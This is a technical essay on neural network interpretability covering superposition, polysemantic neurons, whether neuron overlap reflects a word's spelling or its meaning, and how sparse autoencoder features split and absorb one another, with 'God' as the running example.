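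The limit is even tighter if the readings must be accurate for every possible combination of concepts. If all 100 overlaps in the 4,096-dimensional example had the same sign, the noise would be 100/64, or about 1.56, which is more than the signal. Limiting this worst-case noise to 0.5 with overlaps of 1/√d would take 40,000 dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, Garg's team proved that any single linear map needs a width that grows almost as fast as k² in the range the team studied. Under suitable conditions, searching for the smallest set of concepts that could have produced the vector needs a width of only about k·log(n/k), but it takes more computation than one linear reading.

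### Computing with shared neurons

A model also has to compute new concepts from the ones it stores. Recognising the exclamation could involve an AND that is true when the token is "God" and the passage is casual. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) describes a layer that computes many more ANDs than it has neurons. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs, which are 0 or 1, and has an offset of −1, so it is active only if at least two of its inputs are present. Averaging the neurons connected to both "God" and "casual" approximates their AND. Other pairs can also activate some of those neurons, but this is rare when few inputs are present.

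Shi and colleagues report that, for a fixed number of active inputs, the number of neurons a layer needs to make every possible pair of inputs readable grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of inputs. This holds even if the inputs are themselves in superposition. These results give the growth rate but not the actual number of neurons needed. When each input has its own coordinate, the leading term of the bound is about 25 billion neurons for a million inputs.

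In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied a harder task, in which the same network design must be able to compute any list of ANDs in any order. Specifying a list of N ANDs takes about N·log N bits. A network with a few layers of width d has about d² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, N can't grow faster than d²/log d. For d = 4,096 that is about 1.4 million, ignoring an unknown constant. The number of yes-or-no concepts a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, so by this estimate a model can store far more concepts than it can compute. The limit applies to designs that can handle every list, and a particular list may need far fewer weights.

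Training doesn't always find such solutions. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute that began when Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs and got a lower error than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to unintended mixing of the inputs in the task, and it disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the clean task. With squared error, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. When they raised the error to the fourth power instead of squaring it, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network used 5 to 7 neurons for each input and each neuron for 10 to 12 inputs.

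Hänni and colleagues also showed that suitable random layers make every pairwise AND readable without any training. A probe could therefore find "God" combined with "casual" even in a layer that never learned to combine them.

### Which concepts share

In the two-concept example, errors occurred only when both concepts were present. Two concepts that never occur together can therefore share a dimension as opposite directions without causing errors. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training networks on sets of concepts that either always appeared together or never did.

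Concepts that never appeared together ended up in opposite directions. Pairs that always appeared together ended up perpendicular if there was room. When the researchers gave the network only two dimensions for three such pairs, it placed the members of each pair side by side. Each member then adds to the reading of the other, which does less harm than subtracting from it, since both are present anyway.

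Concepts that appeared together in pairs could also merge. The network then kept one direction for their sum, (a + b)/√2, and discarded their difference, (a − b)/√2. It could still detect the pair but could no longer recover how much of the signal came from each concept. In the experiment with three pairs, none merged when concepts were present in less than about 5% of inputs, and all three had merged once that share reached about 25%.

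A writer who types "God" usually means either the deity or the exclamation, not both. Going by the toy model, a language model could therefore save space by storing both senses along one direction, with the deity at one end and the exclamation at the other. This would go wrong mainly when both senses apply, as in a pun or a curse that is also a prayer, because the two signals would cancel. Editing the vector could also be difficult, because pushing it towards the deity would push it away from the exclamation.

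Two activation vectors can be similar overall even if they store different senses in opposite directions. Suppose each vector has one number for the token "God" and another for its sense, with (3, 1) for the deity and (3, −1) for the exclamation. The sense numbers are opposites, but the cosine similarity of the vectors is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

The same reasoning predicts which unrelated concepts will share space. Elhage and colleagues trained a ten-dimensional network on two sets of ten concepts, where the concepts in each set always appeared together. The directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, so the overlap was between the sets. By analogy, concepts that often occur together in religious texts would stay apart from one another and overlap with concepts from other subjects. The neuron in Anthropic's small model that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text fits this prediction,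 because the two seldom occur at the same point in a text.

Real words have looser and more complicated correlations than concepts that always or never appear together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on data recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. Interference sometimes helped. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so their directions overlapped, and the presence of "December" helped the network read "Christmas" correctly.

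With 200 dimensions, the network grouped related words into clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. To read each of the n words separately and filter out the interference, the network needs a direction of length about 1 for each word, so the squared lengths add up to about n. The penalty favors relying on the main patterns of co-occurrence instead, because the squared lengths then add up to only about d, the number of dimensions.

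The preference for perpendicular directions that Elhage and colleagues found may therefore not hold for ordinary text. In their correlated pairs, the two features' strengths still varied independently, so the model had less shared structure to use. A language model might well place "God" near "prayer" even if it had room to keep them perpendicular. Prieto and colleagues' experiment can't show where a model would place two senses of "God", because its input has only one entry for each word form.

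### Does width limit real models?

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for signs of crowding in how language models improve with size. They first trained toy networks in which some concepts were more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition by making training either shrink the directions or keep them near length 1. With little superposition, the loss depended mainly on how common the dropped concepts were. With strong superposition, the network represented every concept, and the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/d for a wide range of concept frequencies. The average squared overlap falls at the same rate.

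They then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a concept and measured the overlaps in the language-model head, the table that turns the last activation vector into predictions. The squared overlaps again fell roughly as 1/d. To the models' losses they fitted this formula:

L = C/d^α + the loss that doesn't depend on model size

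The fit gave α = 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width would remove about 47% of the size-dependent loss.

This match supports the idea that crowding limits real models, but it could have other explanations. Wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the extra layers also reduce the loss. Shi and colleagues note that the measurements cover only the head, so they don't show what limits the layers in between. The measurements also can't distinguish word senses, since the head has a single vector for the token "God" whichever sense is meant.

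The head has a limit of its own. It gives each token t a score, called a logit, by taking the product of the final vector h with that token's output vector u_t:

logit_t = u_t·h

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking exp(logit) for each token and dividing by the total. With more tokens than dimensions, the model can't set all the logits independently. Suppose h has two numbers and the output vectors are (1, 0) for "bless", (0, 1) for "damn" and (0.7, 0.7) for "zilla". The logit of "zilla" is always 0.7 times the sum of the other two. If the model raises the logits of "bless" and "damn" to 2 each, the logit of "zilla" rises to 2.8, and "zilla" gets 53% of the probability among the three. Links of this kind between tokens are also a proposed explanation for subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another's seemingly unrelated output.

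*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved the general result that if the final vector has too few dimensions for the patterns in the true next-token probabilities, the model's probabilities are wrong in at least one context, however good its other layers are. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) notes that this limit needn't affect which token ranks first. In the example, h = (2, −2) gives "bless" the highest logit, 2, compared with 0 for "zilla" and −2 for "damn", so a model that always picks its most likely token could still choose correctly.

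The output limit seems to matter mostly for narrow models. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) froze several trained models and gave them new heads that could use only a limited number of independent directions. Performance became noticeably worse below about 1,000 directions, regardless of model size. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compared a model's predictions with how often each next token occurred. A table within the head's limit could approximate those frequencies well, but the model didn't take full advantage of this, so much of its error must have come from elsewhere. A larger sample of text than the one used in the comparison might need more dimensions.

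### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

Polysemantic neurons can also appear in a network that has enough neurons for every concept. Lecomte and colleagues studied such networks, and Shi and colleagues summarise the mechanism. The random initial weights can favour the same neuron for several concepts, and training may then preserve this overlap, especially if it adds noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity. If 100 concepts were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron on average, even though at least 900 neurons would be unused.

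Rotation can also make concepts share coordinates. Two concepts can have perpendicular directions that lie at 45° to the coordinate axes, such as (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each concept then affects both coordinates, but the two don't interfere, so a model can read each exactly.

Some apparent patterns may not come from training. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the texts that most strongly activated trained neurons and random directions. The texts seemed to share a theme about as often for random directions as for neurons.

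Capacity does seem to matter in some networks. Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into several sparser ones without increasing the number of non-zero weights. On logic tasks, this made the neurons less polysemantic and improved accuracy, with the largest gains where each neuron had carried the most concepts. But according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each cause.

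A neuron that responds to both prayers and monster films therefore doesn't show that the model lacked the capacity to separate them. Feature 2663 is even weaker evidence for Alexander's guess about capacity, because the feature also depends on the dictionary size.

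## How much of the overlap comes from spelling?

A neuron that is active on "God" in a prayer and in "Oh God, my keys" may combine two concepts, or it may just detect the word. Ait Hou and Hwa make this point about a neuron that is active on "bank" whether it means a lender or a riverside. Under standard measures, such a neuron counts as polysemantic and its overlap as superposition. But if the neuron responds to the word whatever its meaning, it represents one thing, and the overlap doesn't show that the model lacked space to represent the two meanings separately.

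### Same word or same meaning?

To find out how much overlap comes from the word, Ait Hou and Hwa compared four kinds of sentence pairs:

| The two sentences share | Example | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Word and meaning | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (lender) | M_both |
| Word only | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) | M_word |
| Meaning only | "bank" (lender) and "lender" | M_meaning |
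| Neither | "bank" (lender) and "cheese" | M_neither |

The sentences come from SemCor, a collection of 1960s texts in which people labelled the words with WordNet senses. The researchers chose 407 nouns and verbs, each with two senses that are far apart in WordNet and at least five sentences per sense. Only 251 of these words had a usable synonym. The nine models, which had 110 million to 70 billion parameters, were two versions of GPT-2, three of Pythia, two of LLaMA-2, and BERT and ELECTRA, which read text in both directions. The researchers recorded the activity of every neuron in a layer's MLP at the last token of each word, then calculated the cosine similarity between these recordings for each pair of sentences.

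In all nine models, sharing a word produced more similarity on average than sharing a meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa express the difference as a lexical contribution ratio:

R = (M_word − M_meaning) / (M_both − M_neither)

For LLaMA-2-70B, similarity averaged 0.117 when only the word was the same and 0.076 when only the meaning was the same. The difference, 0.041, was 0.45 times the full range from sharing neither word nor meaning to sharing both, so that range must have been about 0.041/0.45 = 0.091.

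If sharing a word adds w to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds m, the ratio R is (w − m)/(w + m), and the word's share of the range is w/(w + m), which equals (1 + R)/2. For LLaMA-2-70B, w is 0.066 and m is 0.025, so a ratio of 0.45 means that the word accounts for about 72% of the range, not 45%. A ratio of zero means that word and meaning contribute equally. In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share falls from about 87% to about 65%.

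"Same word" here means the same dictionary form, so "kick" and "kicked" count as one word even though the model reads different tokens. Identical spelling therefore probably has a larger effect than these figures suggest. *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2021) shows how much the exact form can matter in BERT. When the researchers grouped the first-layer vectors for German words, the groups matched the words' inflected forms with a score of 0.706. The score fell to 0.004 when they replaced each target word with its dictionary form and left the rest of the sentence unchanged, so the original groups must have come almost entirely from the word's form rather than its context.

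Some of the overlap that Ait Hou and Hwa attribute to the word could instead come from related meanings. They judged how far apart two senses were by their positions in WordNet's hierarchy of categories, which puts an animal and a device in different branches even though the computer mouse was named after the animal. The hierarchy would also separate a deity from a guitarist, although "guitar god" is a metaphor based on the deity.

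They also repeated the experiment on Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns with broader sense distinctions, which leave less room for related meanings. GPT-2's ratio was higher there than on SemCor, falling from 0.98 in the first layer to 0.57 in the last, where it was about twice the SemCor value. Related senses are therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, but its size depends on the words and texts chosen.

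### Inherited from the input

Every "bank" starts with the same static vector, so the overlap exists before the first layer does anything. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the layers add to it, because the ratio in the first layer can exceed the ratio for the static vectors:

| Model | Static vectors | First layer | Lowest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.290 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.720 | 0.751 | 0.270 |
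| Pythia-12B | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.288 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.815 | 0.911 | 0.250 |
| BERT | 0.778 | 0.662 | 0.209 |
| ELECTRA | 0.727 | 0.686 | 0.250 |

This comparison covers every model except LLaMA-2-70B. The first layer exceeds the static vectors in all the left-to-right models, but the advantage doesn't last. GPT-2's ratio falls below its starting value in the second layer, to 0.629. The other three left-to-right models in the table are also below their starting values at the next layer with a published figure. BERT and ELECTRA never exceed their starting values.

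The small rise in the first layer doesn't show that the model is merging senses either. Static vectors don't separate senses, so two uses of "bank" are equally similar whether or not they share a meaning. Their ratio is below 1 only because synonyms start out more alike than unrelated words. It can rise above its starting value only if synonyms become less alike relative to the full range.

These figures fit a simpler account, in which the overlap comes from the input and the model gradually removes it. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found a similar decline in the whole activation vectors of GPT-2 and BERT, where the extra similarity between uses of one word shrinks in higher layers. Ethayarajh concluded that variation in a word's vectors depends more on the variety of its contexts than on its number of senses, since "the", "of" and "to" had some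 of the most variable vectors. Ait Hou and Hwa's pairs with the same word and the same meaning are therefore a useful comparison, because their contexts vary too.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found neurons that could remove information about the current token. They searched OPT, a family of open models from Meta, for neurons that respond to a few tokens regardless of what comes before them. The largest model they examined, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 of these token detectors, most of them for variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". When a neuron is active, the MLP adds a fixed vector to the activation vector. For over 80% of the detectors, this vector pointed away from the tokens that triggered the neuron.

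Suppose an activation vector has one number for the word and one for its sense. The vector is (5, 2) in a prayer and (5, −2) in an exclamation, so the cosine similarity is 21/29, or about 0.72. If a detector for "God" adds (−3, 0) to both, they become (2, 2) and (2, −2), and the similarity falls to 0. The detector is equally active in both sentences, so Ait Hou and Hwa's measure would count it as overlap even though it helps to separate the senses. Voita and colleagues didn't study GPT-2 or LLaMA, so it is still unknown whether this explains the falling ratios in those models.

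Some of the remaining overlap may come from cues that appear only after the word. If the only mention of a river comes after "bank", the pair still counts as having different meanings, although a left-to-right model can't use that cue when it processes "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa checked whether the ratio correlated with the word's position, since words near the start of a sentence have fewer earlier cues. They found no significant correlation, but this only partly answers the question, because a word near the end can also come before the only useful cue.

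Unlike GPT-2, BERT and ELECTRA can use cues that come after the word. All three models have the same number of layers and neurons, which allows a rough comparison. The ratio averages 0.48 over GPT-2's layers and 0.40 for each of the other two, which corresponds to a word share of 74% against 70%. The models' training also differed, so later cues may not explain the whole difference. Still, most of the word's share remains even when the model can use the full sentence.

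The experiment doesn't cover words that share only some of their letters, such as "God" and "Godzilla". Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, studied how two Llama models treat words made of several tokens. They trained linear probes to recover the current token and nearby ones from an activation vector. In the early layers, probes at the last token of a multi-token word quickly lost the ability to recover that token and the ones before it. Other tokens didn't show the same loss.

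If "Godzilla" behaves like the tested words, these probes should find little trace of "God" as a separate token at "zilla" after those layers. The model may still store the information in a form that the probes can't read.

### Neurons that respond to both senses

Similarity across a whole layer doesn't show what any single neuron does, so Ait Hou and Hwa also scored each neuron for each word by how many standard deviations separate its average activity on the two senses. Sense-selective neurons score above 2. Sense-blind neurons score below 0.5 and are more active than most. For example, a neuron with a standard deviation of 0.8 that averages 3 on prayers and 1 on exclamations scores 2.5, so it is sense-selective. If it averaged 3 and 2.8 instead, it would score 0.25 and count as sense-blind, provided it was also more active than most.

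They then trained probes on each group of neurons. Probes on the sense-selective neurons identified the right sense 91.1% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a random group and 41.9% for the sense-blind neurons. Probes on all three groups identified the word itself about 85% of the time. Word identity is therefore spread widely through the layer rather than concentrated in the sense-blind neurons.

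The gap between 91.1% and 41.9% may be exaggerated. Guessing between two senses would be right half the time, so 41.9% is worse than guessing. The researchers trained each probe on all but one sentence and tested it on the one left out. This could produce a score below 50% if they also used the same sentences to sort the neurons. Suppose a neuron has the values 2 and 4 on prayers and 1 and 5 on exclamations. Both averages are 3, so the neuron appears not to distinguish the two senses. Leaving out the prayer with the value 4 lowers the prayer average to 2. The exclamation average of 3 is now closer to 4, so a rule that picks the nearer average gets the sense wrong. It also fails on each of the other three sentences. Sorting and testing on the same sentences would also inflate the selective group's score.

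The samples were also small, averaging 10.3 sentences per sense. With ten sentences per sense, a neuron that doesn't distinguish the senses at all would still score above the 0.5 cut-off about 28% of the time because of sampling error. A neuron with a true score of 0.5 would fall below the cut-off nearly half the time. Some neurons are therefore bound to end up in the wrong group.

Sense-blind neurons do much better on the Wikipedia sentences, where a classifier using them got 83.6% right in GPT-2, compared with 89.8% for the most selective quarter of neurons and 88.3% for all neurons. Small differences can add up across a group. If 100 neurons each scored 0.3 and their errors were independent, the combined score would be 0.3·√100 = 3, enough to identify the sense about 93% of the time. Real neurons aren't fully independent, but a group of individually "blind" neurons can still carry information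 about sense.

To avoid relying on sense labels, Ait Hou and Hwa searched for neurons that respond consistently to one word and less to others. Of these detectors, 67.3% were sense-blind. That figure is hard to interpret, because about 72% of neurons with no sense difference would score below 0.5 with ten sentences per sense. Only 0.1% of the detectors were sense-selective, compared with 0.7% to 0.9% of GPT-2's neurons overall, which is better evidence that the detectors respond to the word itself.

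### Disabling and editing neurons

To test whether these neurons affect what GPT-2 does, Ait Hou and Hwa used 53 words and replaced the activity of 142 neurons at a time with its average. They measured the change in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so a rise means worse predictions. Specificity is the size of the difference between the two senses' changes in perplexity.

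| Neurons replaced | Change on sense A | Change on sense B | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 | 0.24 |
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 | 0.66 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 | 2.52 |

The two selective groups have an average specificity of 1.59, 6.6 times that of the sense-blind group. Most of that average comes from the neurons selective for sense B. Replacing random neurons changed perplexity on sense A by 0.64, slightly more than replacing the neurons selective for sense A did, but in the opposite direction. Random neurons also had a higher specificity than sense-blind ones. The experiment therefore supports a special role for selective neurons, but it doesn't show that sense-blind neurons affect the two senses more evenly than any other neurons would.

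In a separate test, GPT-2 favoured words that fit the right sense 73% of the time, such as "loan" for a financial bank and "river" for a riverbank. Replacing selective neurons lowered this rate by 8 percentage points, while replacing neurons that don't distinguish between senses lowered it by less than 1.

Ait Hou and Hwa compared how much the next-token probabilities changed when they replaced selective neurons and when they replaced comparison groups. The change was 3 to 5 times as large for selective neurons in models with up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as large in models with 12 or 13 billion. The changes were small in every case, which is unsurprising because each replacement involved only about 50 of several thousand neurons.

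The researchers also tried changing one sense with ROME, a method that edits a stored association by altering an MLP's weights. They measured selectivity, or how well an edit changed the intended sense without disturbing the other. A standard edit scored 0.519, an edit limited to selective neurons scored 0.540, and one limited to sense-blind neurons scored 0.512. The improvement from 0.519 to 0.540 is statistically reliable (p = 0.002) but small. Choosing neurons this way could help somewhat in changing how a model handles the exclamation "God", but the edit would still be likely to disturb the deity sense.

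### Removing the word's contribution

If the word's contribution lies along a few directions, researchers could remove it before measuring how much concepts overlap. To look for such directions, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average activity for a synonym from the average for each of 62 words. This should mostly cancel the shared meaning and leave the difference between the words. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most.

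Removing the top 20 directions, less than 1% of the dimensions in GPT-2's MLP, cut the similarity gap between same-word and same-meaning pairs by about 60%, from 0.119 to 0.047. The 37% to 51% reductions that Ait Hou and Hwa quote for GPT-2 and Pythia-1B are in the lexical contribution ratio, which fell less because the full range of similarities also shrank. Removing 50 directions reversed the gap, making same-meaning pairs more similar than same-word pairs.

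The reversal may have been almost inevitable, because the 62 differences can span at most 62 dimensions, so removing 50 directions removes most of what distinguishes these words from their synonyms on average. A fairer test would measure the gap on words not used to find the directions.

The published numbers also contain an error. With 20 directions removed from GPT-2, the reported similarity rises by 0.019 for same-word pairs and falls by 0.054 for synonym pairs, which would widen the gap to 0.192. These changes match the reported narrowing only if both signs are reversed. Reversed signs would also make more sense, because removing word identity should make uses of the same word less alike.

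Ait Hou and Hwa also corrected a standard polysemanticity score by lowering it for neurons that detect a word. In GPT-2, this removed the polysemantic label from 6.5% of the flagged neurons at layer 6 and 10.4% on average across the layers. They regard these figures as lower limits because the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word.

They also report that when two inputs activated the same flagged neuron, the inputs contained the same word 57% of the time. This much higher figure is a share of input pairs, not of neurons, and it applies only to a dataset built around ambiguous words. In ordinary text, two passages that activate the same neuron would probably share a word less often. A shared spelling also can't explain the neuron in Anthropic's small model that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text.

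### Word features in sparse autoencoders

Researchers train sparse autoencoders partly to avoid the problems with single neurons, but Ait Hou and Hwa found sense-blind features in autoencoders too. They counted a feature as active for a word if it responded in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one sense. They called it sense-blind if it responded to both senses and its average activity differed between the two by less than half its typical spread.

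In GPT-2, the average share of active features that were sense-blind ranged from 17.7% to 31.7% across five layers with a dictionary of about 32,000 features. With about 128,000 features, it ranged from 22.4% to 32.6%. When Pythia-410M is included, the range is 18% to 36%.

An autoencoder can still distinguish two senses of a word when one of its features blends them. At layer 8 of GPT-2, a word had 18.6 active features on average with the smaller dictionary, and only 2.7 of them were sense-blind. One feature could represent "God" in any use while others represent worship or casual speech, so the features together would still identify the sense.

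Ait Hou and Hwa's main example, feature 5132 at layer 8, may not represent a word at all. They conclude that it encodes lexical form, but it was sense-blind for 232 of the 407 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature that responds to so many unrelated words gives little information about which word is present. Knowing whether it is on or off provides at most one bit, and identifying one of 407 equally likely words takes almost nine.

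Features active this often usually have other explanations. Feature 5132 belongs to a dictionary of 32,768 features that OpenAI trained on GPT-2's layer 8, as listed on Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that in several dictionaries for the same layer, the two most frequently active features always tracked position in the text. One was active about 40% of the time, more so later in the text, and the other about 35% of the time, more so earlier.

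*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports several other kinds of feature in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. Some followed parts of speech, some the main topic of a passage, and some how uncertain the model was about the next token. To check that these features weren't a by-product of training the autoencoder, the researchers removed the directions behind them from the model's vectors and trained a new autoencoder, which learned far fewer such features.

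Any of these could explain why feature 5132 responds equally to both senses of so many words. The activity of a position feature, for instance, wouldn't depend on a word's sense because it doesn't depend on the word at all. One could test this by checking whether feature 5132's activity follows position or part of speech, as Sun and colleagues did for their features.

The answer affects more than one example, because feature 5132 adds 232/407, or 0.57, to the average number of sense-blind features per word. That is about a fifth of the layer 8 average of 2.7. If other frequently active features contribute as much, a few of them could make up much of the reported share.

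Other autoencoder features do seem to follow individual words. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that many features in a widely used set of GPT-2 dictionaries mostly reproduce the current token or its immediate neighbours. Common tokens and short phrases appear so often in the training text that an autoencoder can reduce its average error by devoting many features to them. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) likewise argues that the training objective, which rewards an autoencoder for rebuilding the vector at each token, biases it towards surface features.

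*Tokenized SAEs* therefore proposes giving the autoencoder a lookup table with one learned vector t for each token:

x̂ = D·f + b + t

The table can supply whatever all uses of a token have in common, so the features only need to represent what the context adds. If the vectors for "God" are (3, 4) in a prayer and (4, 3) in an exclamation, the table can supply their average, (3.5, 3.5). The features then add only (−0.5, 0.5) for the prayer and (0.5, −0.5) for the exclamation. The original vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but these remainders point in exactly opposite directions.

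## Does a larger dictionary give each sense its own feature?

A feature may cover several senses of "God" because the model's width is limited or because the dictionary is too small. A larger dictionary can help only with the second problem. In the two-neuron example, it replaced a single blended feature with separate features for prayer and exclamation. The benefit is less reliable in practice. For instance, Ait Hou and Hwa's larger dictionary for GPT-2 had at least as large a share of sense-blind features as their smaller one.

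### How features split

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features for the same layer of 512 neurons. The smallest had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The middle one had three: one mostly for letters in base64, one mostly for digits, and one whose purpose wasn't obvious until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. They called this feature splitting.

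The word "the" in technical writing split by field. Each of the features below makes different words more likely to come next:

| Dictionary size | Where the feature is active | Words it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | Mathematical prose | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| 16,384 | Machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| 16,384 | Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
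| 16,384 | Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

The features didn't form a neat family tree, since some of the finer ones combined parts of several coarser ones.

A closer parallel to "God" is the token "P" at the start of words such as "Pattern". In a small dictionary, one feature was active on every such "P". This puzzled the researchers, because the model can learn what usually follows a token without using its MLP. In larger dictionaries they found many "P" features, which were active in different contexts and had different effects on the model's predictions. Their explanation was that the model already treated these contexts differently, and the small dictionary had combined them into one feature. A feature that is active on every "God" could also be the result of a small dictionary combining different contexts.

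Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features". Similar features would point in similar directions and form clusters, and a smaller dictionary would summarise each cluster with a few broader features. If so, dictionary size would affect only the level of detail.

### How common a concept has to be

The next large test was *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Many features were dead, meaning they weren't active on any of 10 million sample tokens. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live features.

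Even that dictionary was incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. To see what decides whether a concept gets a feature, they checked 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The more common a concept was, the more likely it was to have a feature. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of getting a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is about one occurrence in 12 million tokens. A dictionary would need roughly a billion live features to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

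Suppose "god" is one token in 10,000 and one use in 1,000 refers to an admired person. The "guitar god" sense would then occur once in 10 million tokens, and a dictionary would need about 10 million live features to have an even chance of giving it a feature by this rule. The rule may not hold for senses, because Templeton and colleagues deliberately chose words with few other common meanings. It is also unclear whether the relevant frequency is in the model's training text or the autoencoder's, because the two were very similar.

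A missing feature, like a blended one, doesn't mean the information is missing. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

Both Anthropic papers are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that larger dictionaries yield more features, but left open whether the extra features were the model's own or products of training the dictionary. Later researchers have been less optimistic that they are the model's own.

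### Are the finer features the final ones?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) directly tested the idea of true features in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature breaks down into simpler ones.

To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary then reconstructed the model's vectors more accurately, the feature had added something new. If accuracy fell, the smaller dictionary already covered the same thing, and the reconstruction now included it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted most features by how closely their directions matched those in the smaller dictionary. When they went from 768 to 1,536 features for one layer of GPT-2, 657 features in the larger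 dictionary had no close match in the smaller one. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and where it was active, the smaller dictionary's average squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. So the smaller dictionary described some things too coarsely and missed others entirely.

The features in a large dictionary may not be atomic either. Suppose a model stores three colours and three shapes, with colour and shape in perpendicular directions. A dictionary of six features can represent a blue square with "blue" and "square", each with an activity of 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary of nine can have one feature for each combination, and its "blue square" feature needs an activity of only √2, or about 1.41, to rebuild the same vector. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with the combined features, even though the model stores colour and shape separately.

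Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder used 2,304 building blocks to represent the 49,152 features of a GPT-2 dictionary, with about four blocks per feature. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into blocks for science, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words that start with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a feature's blocks and had to pick that feature out of five, it was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. By analogy, a "God" feature in a large dictionary could combine religion, a person and a capital G.

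The building blocks accounted for only 55% of the variation in the feature directions. They also come from an autoencoder with its own dictionary size, which makes it hard to treat them as final. Leask and colleagues don't rule out that canonical units exist, but they doubt that larger dictionaries will find them. They recommend trying several sizes and using the one that suits the task.

### Absorption

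A larger dictionary can also damage a general feature that a smaller one got right. Suppose a model's vector has one number for religion and one for the deity. "Church" gives (1, 0), and "God" in a prayer gives (1, 1), since a mention of the deity is also religious. Either of two pairs of features can rebuild both vectors exactly. Both pairs have a "religion" feature that points along (1, 0). The "God" feature points along (0, 1) in the first pair and along (0.71, 0.71) in the second, where it includes religion.

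| Token | First pair: religion, God | Second pair: religion, God |
|---|---|---|
| church | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| God | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

On "God", the total activity is 2 with the first pair and 1.41 with the second. Training therefore leads to the second pair, in which the "religion" feature is inactive on the word "God". The encoder can do this by computing ReLU(first number − second number) for the "religion" feature, which gives 1 for "church" and 0 for "God".

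A researcher who looked only at the "religion" feature would see it respond to churches, prayers and saints but not to "God". They might conclude that the model was treating "God" as an exclamation, even though the religion number in the model's vector is 1 for "God" too.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *A is for Absorption*. They first trained an autoencoder with four features on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one concept occurred only alongside another, it produced the pattern in the second pair above.

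They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using the first letter of a word as the general concept because the right answer is always known. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S", but it was inactive on "short", where a separate feature for "short" was active instead. Compared with the first feature, the "short" feature's direction had only about a fifth as much in common with the "starts with S" direction found by a probe, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Disabling it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When they removed the part of its direction that matched the probe, disabling it no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature therefore carried the spelling information in place of the "starts with S" feature, and the model used that information.

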